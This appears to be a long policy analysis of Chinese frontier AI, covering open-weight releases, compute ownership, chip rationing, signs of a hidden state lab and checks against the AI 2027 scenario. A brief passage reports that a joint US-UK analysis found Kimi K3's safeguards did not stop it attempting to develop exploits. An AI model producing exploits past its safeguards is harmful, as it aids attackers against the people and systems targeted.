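K3.1 Pro is the best test so far, because it is almost certainly over the parameter limit and Moonshot published it while the registration duty was in force.

| Company | Released or withheld between 16 October and early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot | published the weights of K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | published DeepInfer and its inference code for Huawei chips; no new flagship weights known |
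| MiniMax | registered several models, some of them not yet released |
| Alibaba | withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max; promised smaller versions |

In July, before the duty to register existed, Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after launching the model as a service. With K3.1 Pro the gap was at most thirteen days, so registration can have added only about two days at most, a delay that could easily have ordinary causes. Moonshot hasn't said publicly that it registered. If it followed the rules, it did, unless it concluded that its largest model was not on the list.

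DeepSeek's releases since the announcement have been code. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) links to a report of 20 October that DeepSeek had fully open-sourced DeepInfer, the software it uses internally to run its models. The release came four days after the ministries proposed restricting several technologies for large computing clusters, so the draft evidently didn't deter DeepSeek from publishing infrastructure code. The larger V4.1-Pro would be its first new flagship since the registration duty began.

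Of the four, only Alibaba is known to have withheld a flagship in this period, and it usually withheld its flagships before the duty existed. There is too little evidence to score Z.ai, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu.

Officials are not known to have refused or delayed an open release since 16 October. That is mildly reassuring, but seven weeks is a short time, and a refusal might never become public. If officials talked a lab out of publishing its weights, the lab would most likely launch the model as a paid service and not mention the weights. The clearest warning would be a lab promising weights by a certain date, as Moonshot did, and then missing that date by months without explanation.

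## Whether researchers and computing power are being gathered into a state project

Officials can control what leaves China without running any of the labs. To turn the labs into a national project, they would have to put several under one command, assign chips centrally, move researchers to secure sites and make rival labs share their results. No leading Chinese labs are known to have merged, and there are no reports of researchers being moved to a secure site. Officials ration some chips, but the companies that receive them still compete with each other.

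| Step | What outsiders would probably see | Closest known case, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several labs under one command | a merger, a common director, cancelled products | Tencent's investments in DeepSeek and Manus |
| Central assignment of chips | companies losing chips to a rival lab | import permits, and priority for Huawei at a chip factory |
| Secure research sites | staff and families relocating | approval for trips abroad |
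| Results shared among rivals | one lab's unpublished methods in another's models | labs copying each other's published methods |

### Labs, staff and results

Alibaba, Tencent, Z.ai and MiniMax are publicly traded, so they would normally have to tell shareholders if they gave up their models or research staff. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance could keep a merger secret for longer, but their customers would notice if they stopped releasing competing products.

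If anything, the number of labs is growing. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that the game developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan are building large language models from scratch. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is even roughly true, Meituan has a cluster that a government would want if it were assembling a single national lab.

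*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes this domestic competition as brutal. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the term "managed pluralism", which suits an industry where many companies compete within limits the state sets.

Researchers also seem to change employers for ordinary reasons. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi. Having to get approval to travel may keep such researchers in China, but it doesn't determine which company they work for.

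Rival labs use each other's results. Kyle Chan noted in written testimony to the US House committee on China that Z.ai and other labs had adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computing and memory a model needs. But DeepSeek had published the design, so an American lab could have adopted it too. It would be much more suspicious if a DeepSeek method appeared in Z.ai's models before DeepSeek had described it anywhere.

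### Who holds the computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power at the equivalent of about 2.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. It adds up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and the capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, instead estimates how much computing China's AI work requires and arrives at 2.8 million. Its writer says the analysis involves a lot of guesswork and warns that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

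Neither total shows who owns the chips, and Epoch AI says it has no complete breakdown of ownership. Ownership has to be inferred from buildings, spending and purchases.

| Holder | Newest indication of its share |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it |
| State telecom companies | own about a third of data-centre capacity |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | together made 208 billion yuan of capital investments in the first half of 2026 |
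| Huawei | about 81,000 H100-equivalents running at its Horinger site, and others elsewhere |
| Local governments | many smaller centres, with no reliable total |

The first two rows come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which maps more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. It counts all data centres, including many without AI chips. The shares overlap because ByteDance can be the tenant in a building that China Telecom owns. A landlord controls the power supply and access to the building, but usually not the tenant's chips or models.

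Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese AI infrastructure investment will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026. ByteDance's expanded plans account for more of the increase than any other company's. Rhodium Group thinks even a more aggressive state would keep putting its money into chips rather than frontier labs.

Local governments' computing power is the hardest to count. Many built AI computing centres after ChatGPT appeared, and in March 2025 MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese media, reported that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. The state gained many centres this way, but many were badly suited to what AI companies wanted.

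Some of Chinese companies' computing power is outside China. Everlyn and colleagues say Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western clouds, and they expect the companies' leased data-centre capacity abroad to double between 2026 and 2029. Beijing could tell ByteDance what to run on those machines, but it couldn't move them to a guarded site in Inner Mongolia.

### What satellites show at Horinger

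*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how much power the servers could draw at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. The estimate is based on the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images bought for the study. A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment limits how much computing it can hold.

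The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. One has far too little cooling for modern AI servers, so the power estimate excludes it. The four densely cooled buildings in the other two could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. At one building, an image seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans have coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning. One of the four buildings showed no sign of operation yet.

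Satellite images don't show the chips inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the kinds of chip it was selling about four months before the building opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. A 910C does roughly 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

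This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the range. After a broad search of China's main data-centre regions, Epoch AI found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one run by the data-centre company VNET and the other by Huawei.

Horinger has about 3% of China's AI computing power, based on ChinaTalk's national total. In the AI 2027 scenario, the merged lab uses almost half of the country's AI computing power by mid-2026, which would take about 16 sites the size of Horinger. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a diverse set of users, though satellite images can't show whose models are running there.

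*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) relays a report that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would be more than Horinger has running. If only DeepSeek's staff use them, this is a growing company buying equipment, but it would look much more like AI 2027 if engineers from Alibaba and Moonshot also trained models there.

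### A network for selling computing power

The national computing network sounds more like pooling computing power than any other Chinese AI programme does, though much of it is more ordinary. China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026) describes a plan to join mobile networks, satellites and national computing power into "one industrial system". Since 2022 the government has encouraged companies to build data centres in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. It also wants to find customers for idle chips, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that officials were working on a national platform to sell surplus capacity.

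Most of the money for computing power is supposed to come from companies. According to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), the NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan of new investment between 2026 and 2030, and says that development relies mainly on enterprises. Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 add up to more than half that amount, so the official figure probably includes a lot of spending that companies had planned anyway. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a separate draft plan that would give the state more influence, with a national network of AI data centres using 80% Chinese technology.

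A customer of such a network rents chips for a job and keeps the resulting model. In a merged lab, one management would decide which model gets trained and who works on it.

The network would also be a poor tool for training a flagship model. The thousands of chips in a training run often have to exchange updates every few seconds, and connections between provinces are slow for this. Chips from different manufacturers also don't work together easily. A government that wanted one huge training run would do better to take over a few of the largest sites. Still, officials could use a national platform to find idle chips if they ever decided to requisition some.

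### Rationing chips

The state has come closest to central allocation in chip manufacturing. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* relays a Wall Street Journal report that authorities were directing the limited output of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, towards Huawei. Doing so leaves less capacity for other chip designers.

But Huawei sells its chips to many AI companies and still has competitors. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that demand is also growing for chips from Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's T-Head unit.

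Officials also decide who may import American chips. In 2025 they told companies to stop buying one Nvidia model, and in July 2026 they were reportedly ready to allow limited purchases of another, the H200. Analysts cited by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times story cited by Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. The Information's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* reports that officials signalled they might also allow purchases of an Nvidia chip for professional computers.

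An H200 has more memory than an H100 but computes about as fast, so the two shipments together amount to less than 1% of the national total. The even split between two competitors matters more than the shipments' small size, because officials building up one chosen lab would have given it all 20,000 chips.

Guidance to buy Chinese chips has had some effect. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance gave them a larger share of its 2026 budget, partly to heed Beijing's call and partly to reduce its geopolitical risk. The next shift followed American restrictions. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026), citing Reuters, says Tencent may move up to half of a planned 30 billion yuan of Nvidia spending in 2027 to Chinese suppliers, possibly including Enflame, a chip company it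 backs. Alibaba is turning to its own T-Head, and ByteDance is putting more money into its own processors. It would be odd for each company to favour a supplier it owns or funds if a central office were assigning these chips.

### State laboratories and the army

China already has state AI laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. A national project could start from one of them, since the laboratory would already have government money, researchers and computing power. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published the weights of Intern-S1, a model for scientific work. It had built the model on Alibaba's Qwen3, which anyone could download, so the work doesn't suggest that the laboratory had access to anything Alibaba was keeping private.

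Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The army can run either company's open models without asking the company, and a supplier can build a product on them without involving DeepSeek's researchers. So the tenders show that the army uses Chinese models, but not that it controls a lab. They also cover only purchases the army was willing to advertise, which would exclude a secret research contract.

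### What a hidden project would leave behind

China has hidden a major scientific project before. Deng Jiaxian, a physicist who led the design of its first nuclear weapons, disappeared from public life for decades. An AI project could use Huawei as cover, because Huawei designs the chips, runs its own data centres and has no publicly traded shares. It could set aside some of its chips for a secret customer without any outside order appearing. Everlyn and colleagues report high vacancy rates in China's data centres and say that published estimates of their capacity differ by a factor of 15, so a building that appeared empty or a few missing megawatts would hardly stand out.

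The size of the project makes a big difference. The table assumes that the project uses only 910C chips and draws as much power per H100-equivalent as the three running buildings at Horinger, which is about 2.7 kilowatts if the four buildings have similar capacity.

| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's total | 910C chips needed | Compared with all 910Cs sold by March 2026 | Power |
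|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.7% | 26,000 | 3% | 53 megawatts |
| 270,000 | 10% | 355,000 | 39% | 720 megawatts |
| 1,350,000 | 50% | 1.8 million | about twice as many | 3,600 megawatts |

Power use would provide only limited evidence of a state project. A project with a tenth of China's AI computing power would need about 3% of the country's data-centre capacity, which it could spread over several ordinary-looking sites. Putting the machines underground would hide the buildings, but the project would still have to release the machines' heat outside.

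The chips would be harder to hide. China is short of chips, so other buyers would notice if two out of every five 910Cs went missing. Huawei has little to spare. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect it to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. A project could hide its purchases better by mixing Nvidia, Huawei and smuggled chips, and it will have more to choose from as Huawei's newer models arrive. But a project using half of China's total computing power would have to take chips from companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, and their own models would suffer.

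The smallest project in the table is a more serious possibility. If each H100-equivalent delivers about 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 20,000 of them deliver 7 × 10^18. At that rate, the rough estimate of 2.4 × 10^25 operations for Kimi K3 would take 40 days:

2.4 × 10^25 ÷ (7 × 10^18) ≈ 3.4 million seconds ≈ 40 days

So a secret lab could train a model as large as K3 in a single building. It would need much more computing power for the experiments before that run, unless it started from a model that Moonshot or DeepSeek had already published. Such a lab could matter a great deal for cyberattacks or weapons, but it wouldn't be a national project, because most of China's best researchers and chips would still be elsewhere.

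Researchers who stop publishing would be another sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar check is possible for Chinese labs, because their technical reports often name everyone who contributed, and DeepSeek's also mark those who have left. One missing name could mean that someone changed jobs or founded a start-up, and a lab might publish less to protect its methods from competitors. It would be more worrying if well-known researchers from several companies disappeared from author lists within a few months. Detecting that would require a systematic count, and a few familiar names still appearing on papers is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

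A merger of several labs would also be hard to hide, because it would involve thousands of employees, their families and their suppliers. Tech Buzz China describes a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng discussed DeepSeek's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems in unusual detail. Officials couldn't keep the travel approvals or the July talks on foreign access secret either.

Finding no public trace is therefore stronger evidence against a very large project than against a small one. Suppose you had thought there was a 10% chance that a project using half of China's AI computing power existed, and a 95% chance that such a project would have left a public trace by now. Finding none lowers the 10% to about 0.6%. For a secret lab with 20,000 H100-equivalents, you might start at 30% and expect a trace only 20% of the time, so finding none lowers your estimate only to about 26%. These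 percentages are invented, but any reasonable ones would give a similar contrast.

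## What the signs predict

Since early 2025, officials have tightened control over researchers, company sales and technology exports, yet DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept publishing their best models. Four explanations fit at least part of this record, and each implies a different prediction for the next year.

| Explanation | Who decides | What it expects by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial closure | companies | more flagships available only as paid services, and stricter licences; companies keen to sell closed models abroad |
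| Controlled export | the state guards people, ownership and know-how; companies decide about weights | automatic licences survive in the final export catalogue; flagship weights keep appearing; more travel limits and blocked takeovers |
| Gradual closure | the state | official testing before release, long unexplained delays, weakened public versions, fewer automatic licences |
| National project | the state | labs under one command, pooled chips, relocated researchers, top models that nobody announces |

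More than one of these explanations can hold at once. Alibaba can keep a model closed to earn revenue in the same month that MOFCOM registers another lab's open release. The real conflict between the explanations is about China's most capable models and who decides what happens to them.

### The case for each explanation

Predicting that labs will close their models for commercial reasons requires the fewest assumptions. A Taipei Times column argued in April 2026 that open release brings a lab prestige but doesn't pay for training and running its models, and it took Alibaba's latest closed model as a sign that these costs were catching up with labs. Jordan, one of four writers who debate the question in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, adds that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai don't own a business like Nvidia's, whose sales grow when models become cheap. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source,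 but not all*, published in The Strategist by an Australian security think tank, reports that Moonshot staff said in May 2026 that their research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the revenue of a closed model. The same article points to a chair's statement from the Shanghai conference in July, which asked governments to respect companies' own choices. Officials who signed up to that would presumably let a lab close its models to stay solvent.

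This explains Alibaba well. It has nothing to say about travel permits or Manus, which no company would have asked for.

The idea behind controlled export, according to Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a Beijing-based consultant, is that China prefers to keep intellectual property and research at home while selling access and operations abroad. He was speaking to Reuters, as reported in EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). On this view, the weights are the part China can give away, and it gets a good deal in return. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which cheap open models attract developers, whose work improves the models and attracts more developers. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds prestige and the damage free models do to American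 labs' revenue. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once sold across Africa, because both offer a nearly free way in but are of little use without the other technology around them. The Strategist reports that Matt Sheehan thinks openness has too many political advantages for the Party to drop it.

The case for expecting gradual closure is that the risks of open release may grow faster than its benefits. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that openness and security become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. Nobody can measure dangerous capabilities reliably, so officials will sometimes misjudge which models are safe to release, and they can't recall a dangerous model once it is open. Jordan gives a political reason to expect the same outcome. Open release brings diffuse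 benefits to China's image and to developers worldwide, while its harms fall on an influential security apparatus that doesn't want to share its hacking tools.

Even Tang Jie, the founder of the open lab Z.ai, wrote in People's Daily in May 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs", which together would help the ecosystem develop and safeguard national security.

The national project has the fewest supporters, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it most fully. In their scenario, China pools its labs because it can't otherwise catch up. If Xi became convinced that AI would decide the balance of power, several companies training similar models on scarce chips would look wasteful. Irene Zhang, another of the ChinaTalk writers, notes that China kept its early nuclear and satellite programmes secret, and that under Mao it built whole industrial cities in remote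 western regions to hide them from the Americans and Soviets. Her colleagues answer that private companies have produced excellent models without state direction, and that Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies how little the state can do in their place.

### How far one sign should move you

A sign supports an explanation only to the extent that it is more probable under that explanation than under a rival one. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the sign if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means that the sign can't tell them apart. To update your view, you multiply the odds you started with by the ratio:

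new odds = old odds × (probability under a national project ÷ probability under controlled export)

All the figures in the following example are illustrative. Suppose that you consider only these two explanations and start at odds of 1 to 4 for a national project, which is a probability of 20%. Then you learn about the travel restrictions. A government running a national project would very likely restrict its researchers' travel, say with a probability of 0.9. But a government that only wanted to keep know-how at home would probably do the same, say 0.8:

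(1 ÷ 4) × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.28, or about 1 to 3.6

So the sign that caused the most alarm has moved the probability from 20% to 22%.

Next you learn that the ministries promise automatic licences for open releases. A government that was pooling its labs' results would have little reason to make it easy to give them away. It might still do so as cover, or because the officials who write export rules don't know about the project, so its probability is 0.1 and not zero. Under controlled export the promise is more likely than not, but the ministries could also have exempted open releases entirely or demanded ordinary licences. Call it 0.6:

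0.28 × (0.1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.047, or about 1 to 21

The probability of a national project is now about 4%. Other inputs give other answers.

| What changes | Final odds | Probability of a national project |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 to 21 | 4% |
| you start at even odds | 1 to 5 | 16% |
| you start at 1 to 20 | 1 to 107 | 1% |
| travel limits are unlikely under controlled export (0.9 against 0.3) | 1 to 8 | 11% |
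| licences are less surprising under a project (0.3 against 0.6) | 1 to 7 | 12% |
| a project would keep up appearances (0.5 against 0.6) | 1 to 4.3 | 19% |

The last row matters most when arguing with someone who suspects a secret project. If you believe such a project would leave the public rules appearing to favor open release, you learn almost nothing from seeing rules that do. Evidence about chips and people is harder to fake than a licensing promise.

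The method can also overstate the probability of a national project if it treats signs with a common cause as independent. Suppose that travel approvals, their extension to families, the new exit rules, the Manus order and the draft export catalogue are each 1.5 times as probable under a national project. Multiplying the five factors gives 7.6, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into almost 2 to 1 in favour of a project, a probability of 65%. But all five measures could come from a single decision to stop technology and talent from leaving. If that decision is 1.5 times as probable under a national project, and the five measures follow from it either way, together they count as one factor of 1.5. The odds are then 3 to 8, a probability of 27%.

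Each new sign should be judged by how probable it is given the signs already counted. Once you know that officials are determined to prevent leaks, a rule about engineers' spouses is almost as likely without a national project as with one. Similarly, the reassuring signs of automatic licences, the exemption for APIs and the quick registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax all come from one ministry's policy, so they should count as one sign.

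Automatic licences are much less useful for separating controlled export from gradual closure. A government that planned to close its best models in stages might well begin with an easy licence, because it could tighten the terms later. If the promise of automatic licences has a probability of 0.4 under gradual closure and 0.6 under controlled export, it shifts even odds only to 3 to 2 in favour of controlled export. The evidence so far makes a national project unlikely but leaves open whether controlled export or gradual closure is more likely.

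### AI 2027's China and the real one

Kokotajlo and colleagues put dates on their claims about China, so anyone can check them.

| Date in the scenario | Claim | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China has computing power worth 3 million H100 chips | close: ChinaTalk estimates about 2.7 million |
| Mid-2026 | the leading Chinese lab is about six months behind | close to the usual estimate |
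| Mid-2026 | the government begins to nationalise AI research | no sign of it |
| Mid-2026 | one collective uses almost half of China's AI computing power | no known pooling; the big companies buy and use their own chips |
| Mid-2026 | a secure zone opens at the Tianwan nuclear plant | no report of one |
| End of 2026 | rival companies share weights and divide up tasks | no known private sharing; several publish weights for everyone |
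| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal an American lab's best model | not due yet |

The scenario did best on quantities. Its estimate of how much computing power Huawei's 910C chips would add was roughly right, because two errors offset each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected 2 million of these chips and counted each as 0.4 of an H100, for a total of 800,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei had sold only about 900,000 by March 2026, but under Epoch AI's newer conversion, each equals 0.76 of an H100, for a total of almost 700,000.

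The scenario also deserves credit on security, though more for what it foresaw in the United States. The fictional Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a by-product of learning to code, and OpenBrain withholds its successor from the public in January 2027. Much the same happened with Anthropic's Mythos about nine months earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timeline forecast, reports in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that Anthropic's April 2026 evaluation of Mythos attributed the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and that the company gave access to only about 40 organisations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) also credits the scenario with predicting something like the June dispute over Fable. The resemblance is real, though the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, so he is judging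 his own work.

AI 2027 correctly predicted that China's leadership would come to see AI researchers and models as security assets, but it was wrong about the form this would take. In the scenario, researchers move into guarded housing beside a power plant. In reality, they have stayed at competing companies but need permission to travel to Singapore. The scenario also has China steal the weights of an American model. If Anthropic's accusations of distillation are right, Chinese labs found an easier way to learn from American models, by training on their outputs, and didn't need to steal any weights.

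AI 2027's correct predictions about security are weaker evidence for its scenario than they seem, because controlled export also predicts that the state will guard its researchers. AI 2027 differs from other forecasts in predicting that labs would merge and chips would be pooled, and those predictions have not come true on schedule.

In April, FutureSearch described China as "noticeably absent" from the year's events and took this as evidence against a major Chinese role, while allowing that the activity might simply be unknown. Within six months, Bloomberg had reported the travel approvals, officials and the labs had discussed limits on foreign access, and MOFCOM had published its draft. FutureSearch's conclusion was premature about how much attention the state was paying, but it still holds about a merged national effort.

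The scenario's defenders can fairly argue that its dates should be later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. It didn't grade the claims about China, which begin in mid-2026. If Chinese politics is slower by the same proportion, nationalisation would start 23 months after the scenario's publication instead of 15, around March 2027, and the theft would move from February 2027 to early 2028.

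That link is plausible, because in the story the leadership acts when it sees how powerful AI is becoming. But FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and his co-writer Eli Lifland brought their own forecasts forward by about a year and a half in April 2026. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research, as of July, as the end of 2028. So the nationalisation did not happen when the scenario predicted, but that date passed only recently. If Chinese labs merged in 2027, the scenario would look mistaken more about the timing than about the event.

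Kokotajlo's team has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance. The team gives such a deal a 5–20% chance. They offer the scenario as a proposal, so it doesn't show whether they still expect China to merge its labs.

### Forecasts for a Chinese Mythos

China specialists mostly ask what Beijing will do when a Chinese lab builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos, which is a narrower question than whether Chinese AI will close. On 18 July 2026, the day after Xi's speech in Shanghai, four ChinaTalk writers assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes. In the first, the lab publishes the weights as usual. In the second, ministries and state companies get the model first, trusted businesses follow, and the public gets limited access months later. In the third, only the lab and the government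 have access to the model, and outsiders hear only rumours about it.

| Writer | Open release as usual | Staged access | Secret state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

None of the four puts the probability of ordinary open release above 45%. They disagree about why the state would intervene and how far it would go. Aqib became more optimistic about openness after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 without incident. Lily worries that everyone qualified to brief the leadership also has a stake in the industry. Zhang argues that a frontier model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory, and that a "let it rip" approach doesn't suit a government that talks so much about prevention.

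These numbers are compatible with a much more open future than they first suggest, because they concern one exceptional model. A state that holds it back could still let labs publish everything else. The secret outcome is also milder than the merger in AI 2027. In ChinaTalk's story, Z.ai keeps selling ordinary products, and its rivals stay in business, although they sign over much of their computing power. The average of 22.5% is therefore too high an estimate for a national project. The forecasts also predate the October draft. Its automatic licences would probably have moved some of the four towards openness, but its ban on exporting malicious-code technology might have moved them back.

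Forecasters who don't give percentages tend to expect a mixture of openness and closure. The Strategist predicts that China will keep sharing many kinds of AI tools but will be less willing to publish the weights of a model of unprecedented power. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, predicts that the commitment to open weights will last "for now".

A test may come soon. Tang Jie told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of 2026. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, estimated in April that competitors were six to eighteen months away, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, predicted that same month that an open model with Mythos-level abilities would appear around 15 December 2026, with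 a range extending to May 2028. They later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match Fable by March 2027, defining a match as a score of 160 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Alibaba's open model of February 2026 scored 148.

### Does control lead to closure or make openness safe?

People who agree about every fact in the October draft can disagree about where it leads, because the same first step would serve two different aims. An official would start by finding out who was about to publish what, whether he intended to end open releases or wanted them to continue without unpleasant surprises.

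Those who expect closure can point to MOFCOM's new advance notice of open releases, and to Thorbecke's warning in The Straits Times that Beijing could stop them. ChinaTalk's staged-access story convincingly explains how a review becomes a barrier without anyone deciding that it should. An official who approves a harmful release will be blamed, but nobody is punished for asking for another month of tests. Jordan also doubts that public promises will hold. He compares Xi's speech in Shanghai with his 2017 Davos speech, which presented China as a defender of open trade. In Jordan's telling, Xi went on to use economic pressure on South Korea, Japan and Australia once security disputes arose.

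The opposite case is that controls on people and companies make a ban on publishing models less likely. If any engineer could leave for California and any start-up could sell itself to Meta, a government worried about losing its lead could protect it only by banning the publication of models. With the controls in place, it can tolerate the release of model weights, which newer models overtake within months. Analysts in Global Times describe export control as normal for a country that once mainly imported technology and now also sells it.

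China's 2020 export restriction on TikTok's recommendation technology is a useful precedent because officials applied it only to the transaction they cared about, a sale of the app, while ByteDance kept running the app around the world. The comparison is imperfect because ByteDance kept its algorithm on its own servers, whereas no one controls a model after it is published.

Webster is wary of assuming that a crackdown must come. He recalls that when American scholars kept asking why China had not democratised as it grew richer, a professor compared this to waiting for Godot. Webster also notes that banning open weights is only one possible response to a dangerous model. Chinese rules already cover training data and later stages of development, so officials could allow a release after requiring the lab to leave hazardous material out of the data or train the model to refuse certain requests.

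The record favours the second side for the models released so far. Officials let Moonshot and DeepSeek publish flagship models in a year when nearly every control on staff and ownership became stricter. But these releases are little evidence of how officials would treat a model the government feared, and they could use the same controls to stop a particular model if the leadership changed its mind.

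Over the next year, the controls will therefore most likely lead officials to treat ordinary flagship models and exceptionally dangerous ones more differently. Officials can allow the release of ordinary flagships with less risk, because they know about the models in advance and the experts who built them can't easily leave. They can also hold back an exceptionally dangerous model more easily, since they can now do so without imposing closure on the whole industry.

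### What could tip the balance

Dangerous cyber ability is the most likely trigger, but the threshold may be higher than outsiders assume. Webster points out that Mythos alarmed people after skilled security experts with Anthropic's resources had used it to search for flaws. A downloaded model helps only attackers who already have everything else they need, including the expertise and hardware to use it. China's networks were also already vulnerable to American spies. But a criminal group could turn a Chinese model against China's state-owned companies, whose security is notoriously poor, as Aqib observes. If people traced a catastrophe abroad to a Chinese model, Webster expects recriminations like those over the Covid pandemic.

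Refusal training may not reassure officials for long. A joint American and British analysis found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Even a laboratory demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen might alarm the leadership as much as a cyberattack would.

A narrower gap with American labs would remove a safety margin for China. Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI systems produce some unexpected danger, the Americans should meet it first. With a lag of about six months, Beijing could watch what happened and block the next Chinese release. It would lose that warning if Chinese labs drew level. China would also have more to lose by publishing its models, because free models help a challenger undercut a rival's prices but let competitors catch up with a leader. K3 gave a limited sign of a narrowing gap in July, when CNAS reports that it took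 first place from Fable 5 within a day on a popular leaderboard for front-end coding, a narrow test of one skill.

New American restrictions could push Chinese labs toward commercial closure or toward a national project. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, urges Washington to tighten controls on computing power and to disrupt distillation by Chinese labs. Kotasthane and colleagues count distillation among the reasons that Chinese models are cheap to train. If the United States stopped it, each new model would cost more, which would strengthen the commercial argument for closure. A national project would also become somewhat more attractive. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's view that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, and if that ended, China would have more reason to pool its chips and researchers.

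Restrictions on computing power could instead encourage labs to publish open weights. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips over the internet, CNAS reports. Researchers at major Chinese labs have been asking whether MOFCOM's draft covers training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad, according to a Reuters source cited by EconoTimes. If both governments are strict, the labs will find it hard to serve foreign customers from rented foreign servers. Publishing weights under an automatic licence, for foreign companies to run on their own chips, would then be one of the few easy ways left to reach those customers.
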